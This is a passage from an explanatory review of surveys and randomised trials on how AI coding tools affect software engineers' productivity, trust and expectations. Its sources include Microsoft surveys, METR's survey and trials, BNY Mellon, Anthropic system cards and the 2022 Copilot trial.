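Professional identity partly explains the pattern. About 97% of developers said coding fitted their professional identity, compared with 31% for documentation. Developers were slightly less open to AI support for tasks that fitted their identity more closely, but used AI slightly more for them. Choudhuri and colleagues think developers protect their ownership of such work while using AI to get better at it. Developers were also more open to AI, and used it more, for tasks that were more valuable or demanding, or for which they felt more accountable. These associations are all modest, and the factors together with developers' experience account for about a quarter of the variation in the answers.

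The survey also asked developers to write where they most wanted AI to help and what they did not want it to handle. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used three language models to sort these answers into categories that two researchers had checked and approved.

| Area of work | Most common request | Share of written answers | What developers wanted to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
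| Development | Cleaning up old code in small, reviewable steps | 50.1% of 353 | Approval of every change, and work that needs specialist knowledge |
| Design and planning | Turning an agreed design into tasks and a draft schedule | 30.5% of 223 | The plan itself and the final design decisions |
| Quality and risk | Writing tests to match each code change | 44.5% of 155 | Deciding what a change must do to pass |
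| Infrastructure and operations | Gathering evidence when an alert goes off | 40.6% of 101 | Any action that affects running systems |
| Documentation and collaboration | Keeping documentation in step with the code | 45.9% of 157 | Mentoring and sensitive communication |

Fewer than half of the developers who completed each block wrote a usable answer, and people with strong views were probably more likely to do so. Still, much of what they asked for would improve quality, which practitioners in the Oulu ranking rated lowest. Microsoft's developers wanted cleaner code, better tests and, in 28% of the answers on development, a check that catches mistakes before a colleague reviews the change. The low ratings for quality may mean that existing tools help too little with it, and they don't show that engineers lack interest in such help.

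Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take over the tedious work around their craft, but not the craft itself. They set some of these limits because they found the tools unreliable, and those limits may shift as the tools improve. The other limits depend on which work developers see as part of their identity and responsibility. Choudhuri and colleagues expect these limits to last, because developers applied them even to tasks they thought AI could plausibly do.

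That is a forecast about engineers' preferences, based on one survey taken before most of them used agents. In July 2025, one respondent did not want AI to write code because they enjoyed writing it, but thirteen months later some developers at the same company were writing almost no code.

### Work that was out of reach

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited another 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to a follow-up survey in August 2026 for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. It included an optional question about whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. The researchers received 355 responses (8.9%) and analysed 331.

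The question asked for something new, but the most common type of answer, at 45%, was about doing familiar work faster. These developers wrote code and tests sooner, found their way around unfamiliar code more quickly, or left an agent working in the background during meetings. This emphasis on speed fits the Oulu ranking, in which productivity came first.

A further 36.9% of answers described work that had been impractical before AI. In 24.2% of answers, developers had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity to do it. For example, engineers who knew only server code now also build user interfaces. In the other 12.7%, developers could have done the work but had never found it worth the effort. Another 12.4% described new work created by AI, such as directing agents, building tools for them and writing the standards their output must meet. The remaining 5.7% named no specific task.

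Time saved is hard to measure when the work would not have been done without AI. One developer used AI to write a script in an hour that replaced 80 hours of manual website updates. Writing it without AI would have taken about 30 hours, which the developer couldn't have justified, and the updates would not have been made by hand either. The saving is 79 hours compared with manual updates, or about 29 hours compared with writing the script unaided. Compared with doing nothing, which is what would have happened without AI, the developer spent an extra hour and produced something useful, a gain in value that hours saved don't properly measure.

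Quality came up less often, with about 6% of the answers mentioning a wider scope or greater rigour, such as more thorough tests or deeper analysis. The question did not ask about quality, so this is weak evidence of what developers thought of it.

Several answers also relate to the boundary from the year before. These developers had come to delegate writing code but not approving it. One said that AI wrote more than 90% of their team's code and that humans acted as "a protective layer". Another opened an editor mainly to compare versions and make small corrections. A third insisted on being the gatekeeper who takes responsibility for AI-generated work before it joins the shared code.

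The two surveys reached different people, so they can't show how many developers changed their minds. The later question also invited success stories, and 89% of those who answered it said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". Still, the answers suggest that developers' attachment to writing code is less permanent than their insistence on having the final say.

### Have engineers become more trusting?

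In Stack Overflow's surveys, which cover many companies and several years, the share of respondents with favourable views of AI tools fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, while the share with unfavourable views rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. In 2026, 62.0% were favourable and 21.5% unfavourable (Stack Overflow, 2026). Opinion has hardly moved since 2025, even though many more engineers now use agents. Negative views tripled so abruptly between 2024 and 2025 that a change in who answered may explain some of the rise.

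Trust in the output of AI tools followed a similar path at first. Tech.co's *Survey* gives 42% for 2023, 43% for 2024 and 33% for 2025. For the same 2025 survey, Jeffrey's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* reports 29%, down from 40%, and Stack Overflow now gives 31%. These figures may refer to different groups of respondents, but all of them indicate a drop of roughly ten percentage points. Some of the drop may be due to a neutral option that Stack Overflow says it added to the questionnaire in 2025, which attracted people who would otherwise have had to choose a side.

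For its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow replaced answer options about how much people trusted AI with options about when they trust it. It then announced "a huge increase", with more than 87% of respondents having some level of trust in AI's output.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
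| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it". An engineer who checks every line because she often finds mistakes could truthfully choose the most popular answer, though a year earlier she might well have said that she distrusted AI. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would look like a further fall from 2025. Because the question changed, neither figure can be meaningfully compared with the 2025 result, and the surveys can't show whether trust has recovered. Most engineers surveyed in 2026 attached conditions to their trust.

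Results for individual tasks are just as hard to follow over time. In 2024, respondents selected the tasks for which they used AI, and 82% chose writing code, 57% debugging and 40% documentation. In 2025, Stack Overflow split the tasks by whether people relied on AI mainly or only partly, and it calls direct comparison tricky. The population also changed, as Our World in Data notes that the 2026 survey no longer asked whether people were developers by profession. Analysts therefore have to use respondents who create code as a primary part of their job.

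In 2026, about 75% of respondents rated AI as useful or very useful for implementation and 73% for debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), according to Ardan Labs. Only 35% rated it that highly for communication, and 46% neither used it for that nor planned to. Microsoft's developers had similarly preferred to handle communication themselves.

In the 2025 survey, only 4.4% of respondents thought AI tools handled complex tasks very well, while about 40% rated them poor or very poor, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The most common frustration, cited by 66%, was with answers that are almost correct. Their errors take careful reading to catch, which may be why so many engineers' trust depends on how easily they can check the answers.

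In 2025, 76% of Stack Overflow's respondents did not plan to use AI for deployment or monitoring, The Decoder reports, while Microsoft's developers said that same summer that they wanted more help with this kind of operations work. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Stack Overflow asked what people planned to do, presumably with the tools they knew, while Microsoft's developers were asked where they would like AI to play a role. They wanted a tool that reads logs, assembles evidence and suggests causes, but refused to let it change a running system without a human's approval.

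## How large a gain do engineers report and expect?

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for value were lower, from 1.4x to 2x depending on the question. For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The median perceived effect was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median expected effect for March 2027 was 2.5x.

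### Who answered METR's survey

Only 87 of the respondents were software engineers. The rest included 129 academics and PhD students, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers, so the medians describe technical workers in general more than they describe engineers.

METR found these people on GitHub and X, in university and conference directories, and among its own staff and their professional contacts. About 2% of those it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some people with no strong feelings about AI. Even so, METR suspects that those who started and finished the questionnaire had often thought a lot about the topic or held unusual views on it.

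They were also ahead of most developers in the tools they used. Half regularly used Claude Code, compared with 39% of developers in JetBrains' survey a few months later who used it at work. On average they had programmed for 12 years, but had used AI to program for only 19 months and agents for seven months.

### Speed and value

On speed, METR asked how much longer tasks would take without AI. Its three value questions were about what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The table shows how an engineer who believes AI doubles the value of her work should answer them.

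| What METR asked | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How many months she would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 2 |
| How many copies of her, with the same skills but no AI, her team would have to hire to replace her | 2, or slightly more, because people who share a job lose time coordinating |
| What fraction of the value she would have produced without AI | One half |

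The time AI saves on a task can overstate the value it adds when AI changes what people choose to work on. Suppose an engineer spends 38 hours of her week on her usual work, where AI doesn't help her, and two hours using AI to build a dashboard. The dashboard would have taken 20 hours without AI, but she would give up only three hours of her usual work to have it.

| | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI | Worth in hours of usual work |
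|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Dashboard | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 58 | 41 |

speed multiplier = 58 / 40 = 1.45x

value multiplier = 41 / 40 = 1.025x

She can truthfully report that AI makes her 45% faster, although it has added only 2.5% to the value of her week. Before AI, she was right not to build such a dashboard, because it would have taken 20 hours and been worth only three hours of her time.

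In a note on this problem from May 2026, METR (2026) distinguishes between old tasks, which people would do if they had no AI, and new tasks, which they choose once they have it. METR defines a speed multiplier for each:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they would take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

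In the example, the uplift on old tasks is 40/40, or 1x, and the uplift on new tasks is 1.45x. The gain in value lies between them, provided that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. It can't be smaller than the uplift on old tasks, because the engineer could stick to those tasks and get through more of them. It can't be larger than the uplift on new tasks, because if the new work were worth more than the time it would have taken without AI, she would have been better off doing it before.

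In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which each take an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so she goes from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests. Her old work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. Her new work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 1.41x.

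These three figures are close together because AI has sped up only one task, and by a factor of two. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the figures are further apart, at 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. METR expects the gaps to grow because agents can now finish some projects that would take a person days or weeks. It uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has reduced the time it takes.

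The estimated uplift on new tasks can be large, as an earlier analysis of METR's own staff shows. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared the estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times the actual times, depending on the person. METR considers this a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower.

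The ordering of the three measures can fail in practice. Engineers divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also spend hours learning to use an agent that doesn't help them yet. Choudhuri and colleagues object to speed as a measure for a different reason. They compare it to judging electricity by how much faster it turned the machines in a factory built for steam, when the larger gain came from work that had not been possible before. If a task was impossible without AI, its speed multiplier is unlimited regardless of the task's value.

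METR had expected an even larger difference between speed and value than its survey found. It also thinks people tend to answer in terms of speed whatever the question, which would push up the answers on value.

### Do the answers agree with each other?

METR designed the questions about months and about the fraction of value to mirror each other, so someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that she would have produced half the value. The two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give higher figures than the question about months, but it did not clearly do so. The answers to the three questions were only moderately correlated.

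This suggests that many respondents had a rough sense that AI helps them a lot but converted it into a different number each time. Closer agreement between their answers would have been only weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because people can hold a mistaken belief consistently, and some may have noticed that the questions overlapped and adjusted their answers to match.

METR removed ten of the 359 responses for poor quality. It gave each response points for suspicious signs and dropped those with more than five points. For example, claiming to have used agents for longer than AI tools of any kind added three points, and giving answers about months and copies that differed by a factor of three added one. About two-thirds of all respondents showed at least one suspicious sign, most often because the shares of working time they gave added up to far more than 100%.

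The scoring system favours optimists in one respect, because it also gave respondents points towards exclusion for saying that AI's contribution had fallen or would fall. Someone who thought it had halved in the past year and would halve again in the next would have received six points, enough on their own to exclude her. Only ten respondents were excluded, so this can't have changed the results much. But METR says the median for speed is sensitive to how strict the filter is, so the 3x figure is less reliable than the figures for value.

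### The forecast for 2027

Going by the medians, respondents believed that their value multiplier had risen by about 54% in the year to March 2026 (from 1.3x to 2x), and expected it to rise by another 25% the following year. METR's survey does not show why they expected slower growth. They may have thought that AI had already taken over the work it does best, or they may have been more cautious about the future than about the past.

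The figure for March 2025 is a recollection from a year later. It is close to the 1.25x speedup that developers in METR's timed trial believed they had at about that time, although their recorded times showed that they were slower. People can therefore remember accurately what they believed and still be wrong about the actual effect.

METR would like to survey the same people again. A repeat survey would show whether those who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 think they have reached it, but it would not measure their actual gain.

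### Who reports more, and who less

Reported gains in value were larger among the respondents who used AI most, those with more experience of AI tools, users of Claude Code or OpenAI's agent Codex, and people at start-ups. Practice may increase the benefit, but a selection effect would produce the same pattern.

METR's own employees gave the lowest figures for value of any group. METR offers four explanations:

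- They know about its finding that developers overestimate their gains, and have corrected their own estimates towards the truth.
- They know about the finding and have corrected too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to work where AI would add a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first. A survey that told only half of its respondents about the finding could show whether knowing about it lowers people's estimates. Checking whether the lower estimates are more accurate would require measuring the actual gain.

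METR also examined the claims of the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and did not confirm a gain that large for any of them. It could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions of their agents did not match its own sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

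Seven people out of 349 have almost no effect on a median, and METR still considers the typical answers plausible. But it thinks respondents might have given lower figures if they had spent longer on the question.

### Less than an hour a week at a bank

The American bank BNY Mellon got much smaller figures when it surveyed its own engineers about GitHub Copilot. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 anonymous responses from a majority of the engineers with access to the tool. About 60% of respondents said that Copilot saved them less than an hour a week. An hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, equivalent to a speed multiplier of about 1.03x.

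Yet 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers who saved no more than half an hour a week were very satisfied, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 people at the bank, and some of their answers help explain this. One engineer, who had to upgrade 30 to 40 software libraries, no longer looked anything up on Stack Overflow. Others liked not having to interrupt a colleague for help. An engineer may value these conveniences highly without saving much time, so satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence of a large gain in productivity.

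Several differences between the surveys may explain the gap between 1.03x and METR's 2x. BNY Mellon asked only about Copilot, while half of METR's respondents regularly used a more autonomous agent. The bank reached a broad group of its own staff, while METR heard from the few who were willing to complete a long questionnaire about AI. The bank's highest answer option was "2+ hours per week", so an engineer whose output had doubled would have given the same answer as one who saved two and a half hours. But that limit can't explain why most people chose the options below an hour. DX, whose survey platform the bank used, says other companies of similar size report larger savings on average.

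### Surveys inside Anthropic

Some of the highest estimates come from staff at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a document called a system card on the abilities and risks of each major model. The company surveys its technical staff partly to find out whether AI is accelerating its research.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that staff estimated their productivity gain at between 30% and 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a median of 100% (2x). According to METR, fewer than 20 people took part. Anthropic notes that these estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys, which had focused on "superusers". This suggests that the choice of respondents can greatly affect the results.

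Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an average of about 4x compared with no AI. METR describes the source as a poll of 130 people on the chat service Slack. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers. For answers of 2x and 16x, it is about 5.7x, while the ordinary average is 9x. The new model may have helped staff a lot, but the surveys also differed in size and averaging method, so the two results don't show that the gain had doubled.

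It is also unclear what the 4x refers to. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic did not publish the question. Staff may have meant that the tasks they now do with AI would take four times as long without it. Or they may have been making the much stronger claim that AI helps the company as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author guesses, with low confidence, that this second effect is about 1.55x, and he expects that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

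Despite the 4x figure, Anthropic estimated that its research as a whole had accelerated by less than 2x. Research also requires computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't increase. The company followed up on early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

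Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) gives no multiplier from staff. It describes a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement, but well short of a lasting doubling of the company's pace. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The dates and methods differ, but the estimates are smaller for measures closer to the company's goal of faster progress: 8x for the amount of code, about 4x for staff's own productivity, and less than 2x for progress itself.

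An older study may help explain why. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They reported getting much more done and taking on tasks they had previously neglected. Some of those tasks may have been valuable all along, but others may have been like the dashboard, raising speed much more than value.

Anthropic's staff are also judging a tool their employer sells, and their answers aren't always anonymous. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name.

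### What executives expect

In November 2025, the most ambitious companies were aiming to double their software development performance, according to *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG puts the actual productivity gain at more than 30% for the best-performing tenth of organisations. It takes the targets as a sign of greater gains to come, but they show only what managers hope for, and BCG has a commercial interest in high expectations because it advises companies on adopting AI.

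Those executives were aiming for roughly the gain that METR's median respondent claimed a few months later. But doubling an organisation's output is much harder than doubling one's own. Houck and colleagues put writing, testing and debugging code at 25–30% of an average developer's day. Even if AI did all of that instantly, the rest of the work would still take at least 70% of the time, which limits the multiplier to about 1.4x. To reach 2x, AI would also have to speed up planning, meetings and reviews, or help engineers do much more valuable work. The same limit applies to METR's respondents, unless they spend far more of their time on code than the average developer does.

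Chief executives are less positive about their results so far. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 of them in 95 countries. Only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and reduced costs, and 56% said they were getting nothing out of it, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting*. These answers cover AI in the whole business, so they don't contradict engineers who say it speeds up coding, which can save a team many hours without affecting revenue.

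Managers may also see different problems from the people they manage. Atlassian (2025) reports that leaders and developers disagreed in the previous year's survey about what causes friction in developers' daily work. METR nevertheless advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce, because they may be less biased than the employees. That advice concerns managers who can compare what their own staff produce, and it would not make a company-wide target more reliable.

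### Would engineers give up pay to keep AI?

If AI really doubles the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot of money to keep it. METR therefore asked respondents how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of salary.

If pay were proportional to the value of the work, an engineer with a multiplier of 2x would earn half as much without AI, so she should be willing to give up as much as half of her pay to keep using it. Giving up 29% would fit a multiplier of about 1.4x (1 / 0.71), the lowest of METR's three medians for value. METR considers the typical answers here broadly consistent, but the evidence weak.

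Pay does not follow output so closely. If an engineer produces more, most of the benefit goes to her employer, so she may not want to pay for the tool herself even if it is worth a great deal. A given share of salary also means more to some people than to others. METR did not have reliable salary figures, because it had Claude estimate them from each person's employer and location. Individual answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary.

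The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by naming a high figure. An engineer might pay to keep a tool that saves no time because it makes the work more pleasant or she is afraid of falling behind her colleagues. METR suggests that researchers could improve on this study by actually taking AI away from some participants for a month and by asking what employers would pay to keep it. They could also ask about other tools, such as the internet or a calendar, to see whether people name unusually high figures for anything they use every day.

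Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports a similar preference, for unlimited AI access over a 10% pay rise in 2027. Forgoing a rise is easier than taking a pay cut, because people usually mind losing money they have more than missing out on extra. The preference is also weak evidence of how much developers value having AI at all, since the alternative to unlimited access may be limited access.

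METR (2026) found that some developers were staying out of its later timed trial, which paid $50 an hour, because they expected AI to help them so much that they did not want to work without it. Turning down paid work is better evidence of belief than an estimate in a questionnaire, but METR had earlier paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate may have put some people off.

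## Do engineers' forecasts hold when their tasks are timed?

The trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025 is one of the most direct checks on engineers' forecasts. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then recorded how long it took.

Becker and colleagues recruited developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers by the hour, because a bonus for finished tasks might have led them to cut corners or split up the work.

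### From forecast to recorded time

Each developer listed real issues in their project, such as bugs to fix, and broke up larger ones so that most would take no more than two hours. They estimated how long each issue would take without AI and how long it would take if they used AI as well as they could. They also rated how familiar they were with that type of task. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each issue, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110.

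When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most worked in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time. METR gave them Cursor subscriptions and a short training session in which they practised giving the agent instructions and undoing its changes.

Developers reported only their active working time. If a colleague took three days to review a pull request and the corrections then took 20 minutes, only the 20 minutes counted. Developers usually recorded their screens, so METR could check the reported times and see how the developers had spent that time. After the last issue, each developer estimated AI's overall effect as a speed multiplier.

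The forecasts for all 246 issues total about 457 hours without AI and 348 hours with it, a saving of 24%. The table compares this with the later estimates and the recorded times.

| Estimate or result | Time change with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64x |
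| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Recorded times | 19% more | 0.84x |

The 95% interval for the recorded change is 2% to 39% more time, or multipliers of 0.98x to 0.72x. The multipliers for the experts and for the developers' later estimate are approximate because they are calculated from averages of many people's answers.

The developers expected the tools to save them time but took longer with them, and weeks of use barely changed their minds. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although they had read a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate forecast.

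In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) puts the developers' error at 43 percentage points and calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers expected. The 56% figure seems to come from dividing 1.19 by 0.76, so it is right only if their forecasts of the time needed without AI were accurate on average.

Developers misjudged the difference AI would make, but they were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without.

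### 19%, 24% or 34%?

On average, the issues with AI took 34% longer than those without. But by chance they were also slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

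time change = e^b − 1

A result of 19% corresponds to a b of about 0.17. Because the equation uses logarithms, it measures the typical proportional change, and a ten-minute fix counts as much as a four-hour one.

An employer may care more about total hours. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% from METR's public data and then estimated, again correcting for difficulty, that total hours were 24% higher with AI. The developers' forecast of 24% less time is also based on total hours, so it is best compared with this estimate, which makes their error slightly larger.

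Lijo also recalculated the interval around the 19% with a method designed for small numbers of participants. It runs from 0.2% less time to 42% more, so the data are only just compatible with AI having made no difference. The 24% saving the developers forecast is far outside this interval, so the trial is stronger evidence that they were too optimistic than that AI slowed them down.

An average also doesn't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. For example, three tasks might take 40, 60 and 80 minutes with AI, while three similar ones take 30, 50 and 70 minutes without it. The average time is 20% longer with AI. AI may have added ten minutes to every task, in which case it never helped. Or it may have shortened two of the three tasks, from 50 minutes to 40 and from 70 to 60, and lengthened the other from 30 to 80.

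Lijo calculates that AI could have helped with from 3% to 82% of the issues in METR's data. A developer who remembers AI saving time on most tasks could therefore be right, even if AI slowed their work overall.

### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the other ten. They had too few tasks to test each explanation rigorously, and they describe this part of their work as speculative.

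One of the five is the developers' optimism about AI. They did not have to use it, so any who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. They presumably kept using it because they believed it was helping.

The other four concern the developers' knowledge and the limits of the tools. The slowdown was greater on the types of task developers knew best. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) thought AI had saved three hours, but another saw no way for an agent to beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. The projects were also large and complex, and agents sometimes made strange changes in unrelated places. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor, and every developer reported having to modify AI's code. Finally, the tools lacked unwritten knowledge, for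 instance that an odd-looking line had to stay so the program would still work with old data.

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, as well as time writing prompts.

The next table shows some of the explanations that did not hold up well.

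| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers misreported their time | For the same issues, screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and reported times gave 24% |
| They abandoned hard issues when they couldn't use AI | Those who finished everything they had committed to were still 21% slower |
| They were using an unfamiliar editor | Those who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower |
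| They broke the rules | AI appeared in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of issues where it was banned |
| They hardly used AI when they could | They used no AI in only about 16% of the labelled recordings of issues where it was allowed |

Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' results did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with it, but the one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR they had more than 100 hours of experience with Cursor. That developer had been slower with AI, and counting them among the experienced users reduces the group's apparent speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

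Another objection is that developers may have done more work on the issues where they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and longer code can do the same job. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when we would expect them to be slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

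### One participant's account

One of the 16, who maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, later published an account of the trial. It covers 19 tasks and about 31 hours of work over several weekends in March and April 2025.

Some tasks done with AI took far longer than estimated. A performance problem estimated at 30 minutes took more than four hours, as did writing a large set of tests estimated at one hour. The agent did not follow the conventions of the existing tests, got stuck on simple formatting errors, and kept adding a constant that was not in the official web standard. Even with heavily refined instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again.

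This developer had felt faster with AI but, after looking back through their notes, was not surprised to have been slower. Trying to get the agent to do everything had made repetitive work feel like a game, which was more fun but probably no faster. On the tasks without AI, the developer just sat down and coded. The screen recording discouraged distraction, which may have made work on both groups of tasks faster than usual.

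The developer also warns against reading too much into single tasks, because estimates were wrong in both directions, with and without AI. They doubt that more training would have helped much, and think it would be better to run several agents at once and review one agent's work while the others continue. The trial did not test this, because participants worked with one agent on one task at a time.

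Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows most developers. Their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also leave open whether later models would speed up the same people on the same projects.

### The Copilot trial of 2022

In an earlier trial, AI saved a lot of time, and its users underestimated the saving. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which tested GitHub's code completion tool, Copilot, in May and June 2022. Three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its parent company, Microsoft.

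The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that turned the text of a request into the text of a response, but did not need to handle real network traffic. The clock started when a participant copied the starting files and stopped when their code first passed all 12 automatic tests. Participants could see the tests and earned more for finishing faster, from $20 up to $160.

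Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89% less time. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion.

Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked the participants how much Copilot had helped, and the average answer was 35%. In one place they say the question was how much faster people had finished, and in another that it was the percentage gain or loss in productivity. Both they and Lobentanzer compare the 35% directly with the 55.8%. But 55.8% is a reduction in time, and a gain in productivity has to be converted into a reduction in time before the two can be compared.

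| | Time change | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded times | 55.8% less | 2.26x |
| Estimate, if 35% means higher productivity | 26% less | 1.35x |
| Estimate, if 35% means less time | 35% less | 1.54x |

Participants underestimated the gain on either reading of their estimate. If they meant productivity, the fair comparison for their 35% is a gain of 126%, so the underestimate is much larger than it first appears.

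But these estimates are weak evidence of how well people can judge a tool they have used. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also gave an average estimate of 35%, so the people who had just used it for an hour or so were no more accurate. Nobody made a forecast before starting, so the trial does not test expectations as METR's does.

The two trials differ in many ways that might affect the result. The freelancers had six years of programming experience on average and started from a nearly empty project with a precise specification. They had no older code to understand and no reviewer to satisfy, and their program did not need to last. Becker and colleagues add that language models' training data probably contained many similar web servers.

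Even so, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the number became the most frequently repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, and every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect. The number is still sound evidence about a 2022 completion tool on one small task, but it was never an estimate of how much time an engineer would save in a normal week.

### METR's late-2025 experiment

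In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools to track how AI's effect on developers' productivity was changing. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, the developers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI saved time.

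| Group | Time change with AI | 95% interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The returning developers' result differs by 37 percentage points from the 19% slowdown in the first trial, which suggests that the tools had improved or the developers had learned to use them better. But only ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and the intervals from the two trials overlap slightly.

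The new developers' smaller gain is more puzzling, because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where the explanations for the first trial imply a larger gain. With such wide intervals, the difference between the groups may be due to chance, or the groups may have held back different kinds of work.

### How expectations kept people and tasks out

METR considers its own results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to expect so much of AI. Participants in this kind of trial must be willing to do about half of their tasks without AI, which is more unpleasant for people who expect more help from it.

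Some developers therefore did not take part at all. One of the original participants was torn between wanting to help with the research and enjoying AI too much to give it up. The new experiment also paid less, so developers gave up less money by refusing, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

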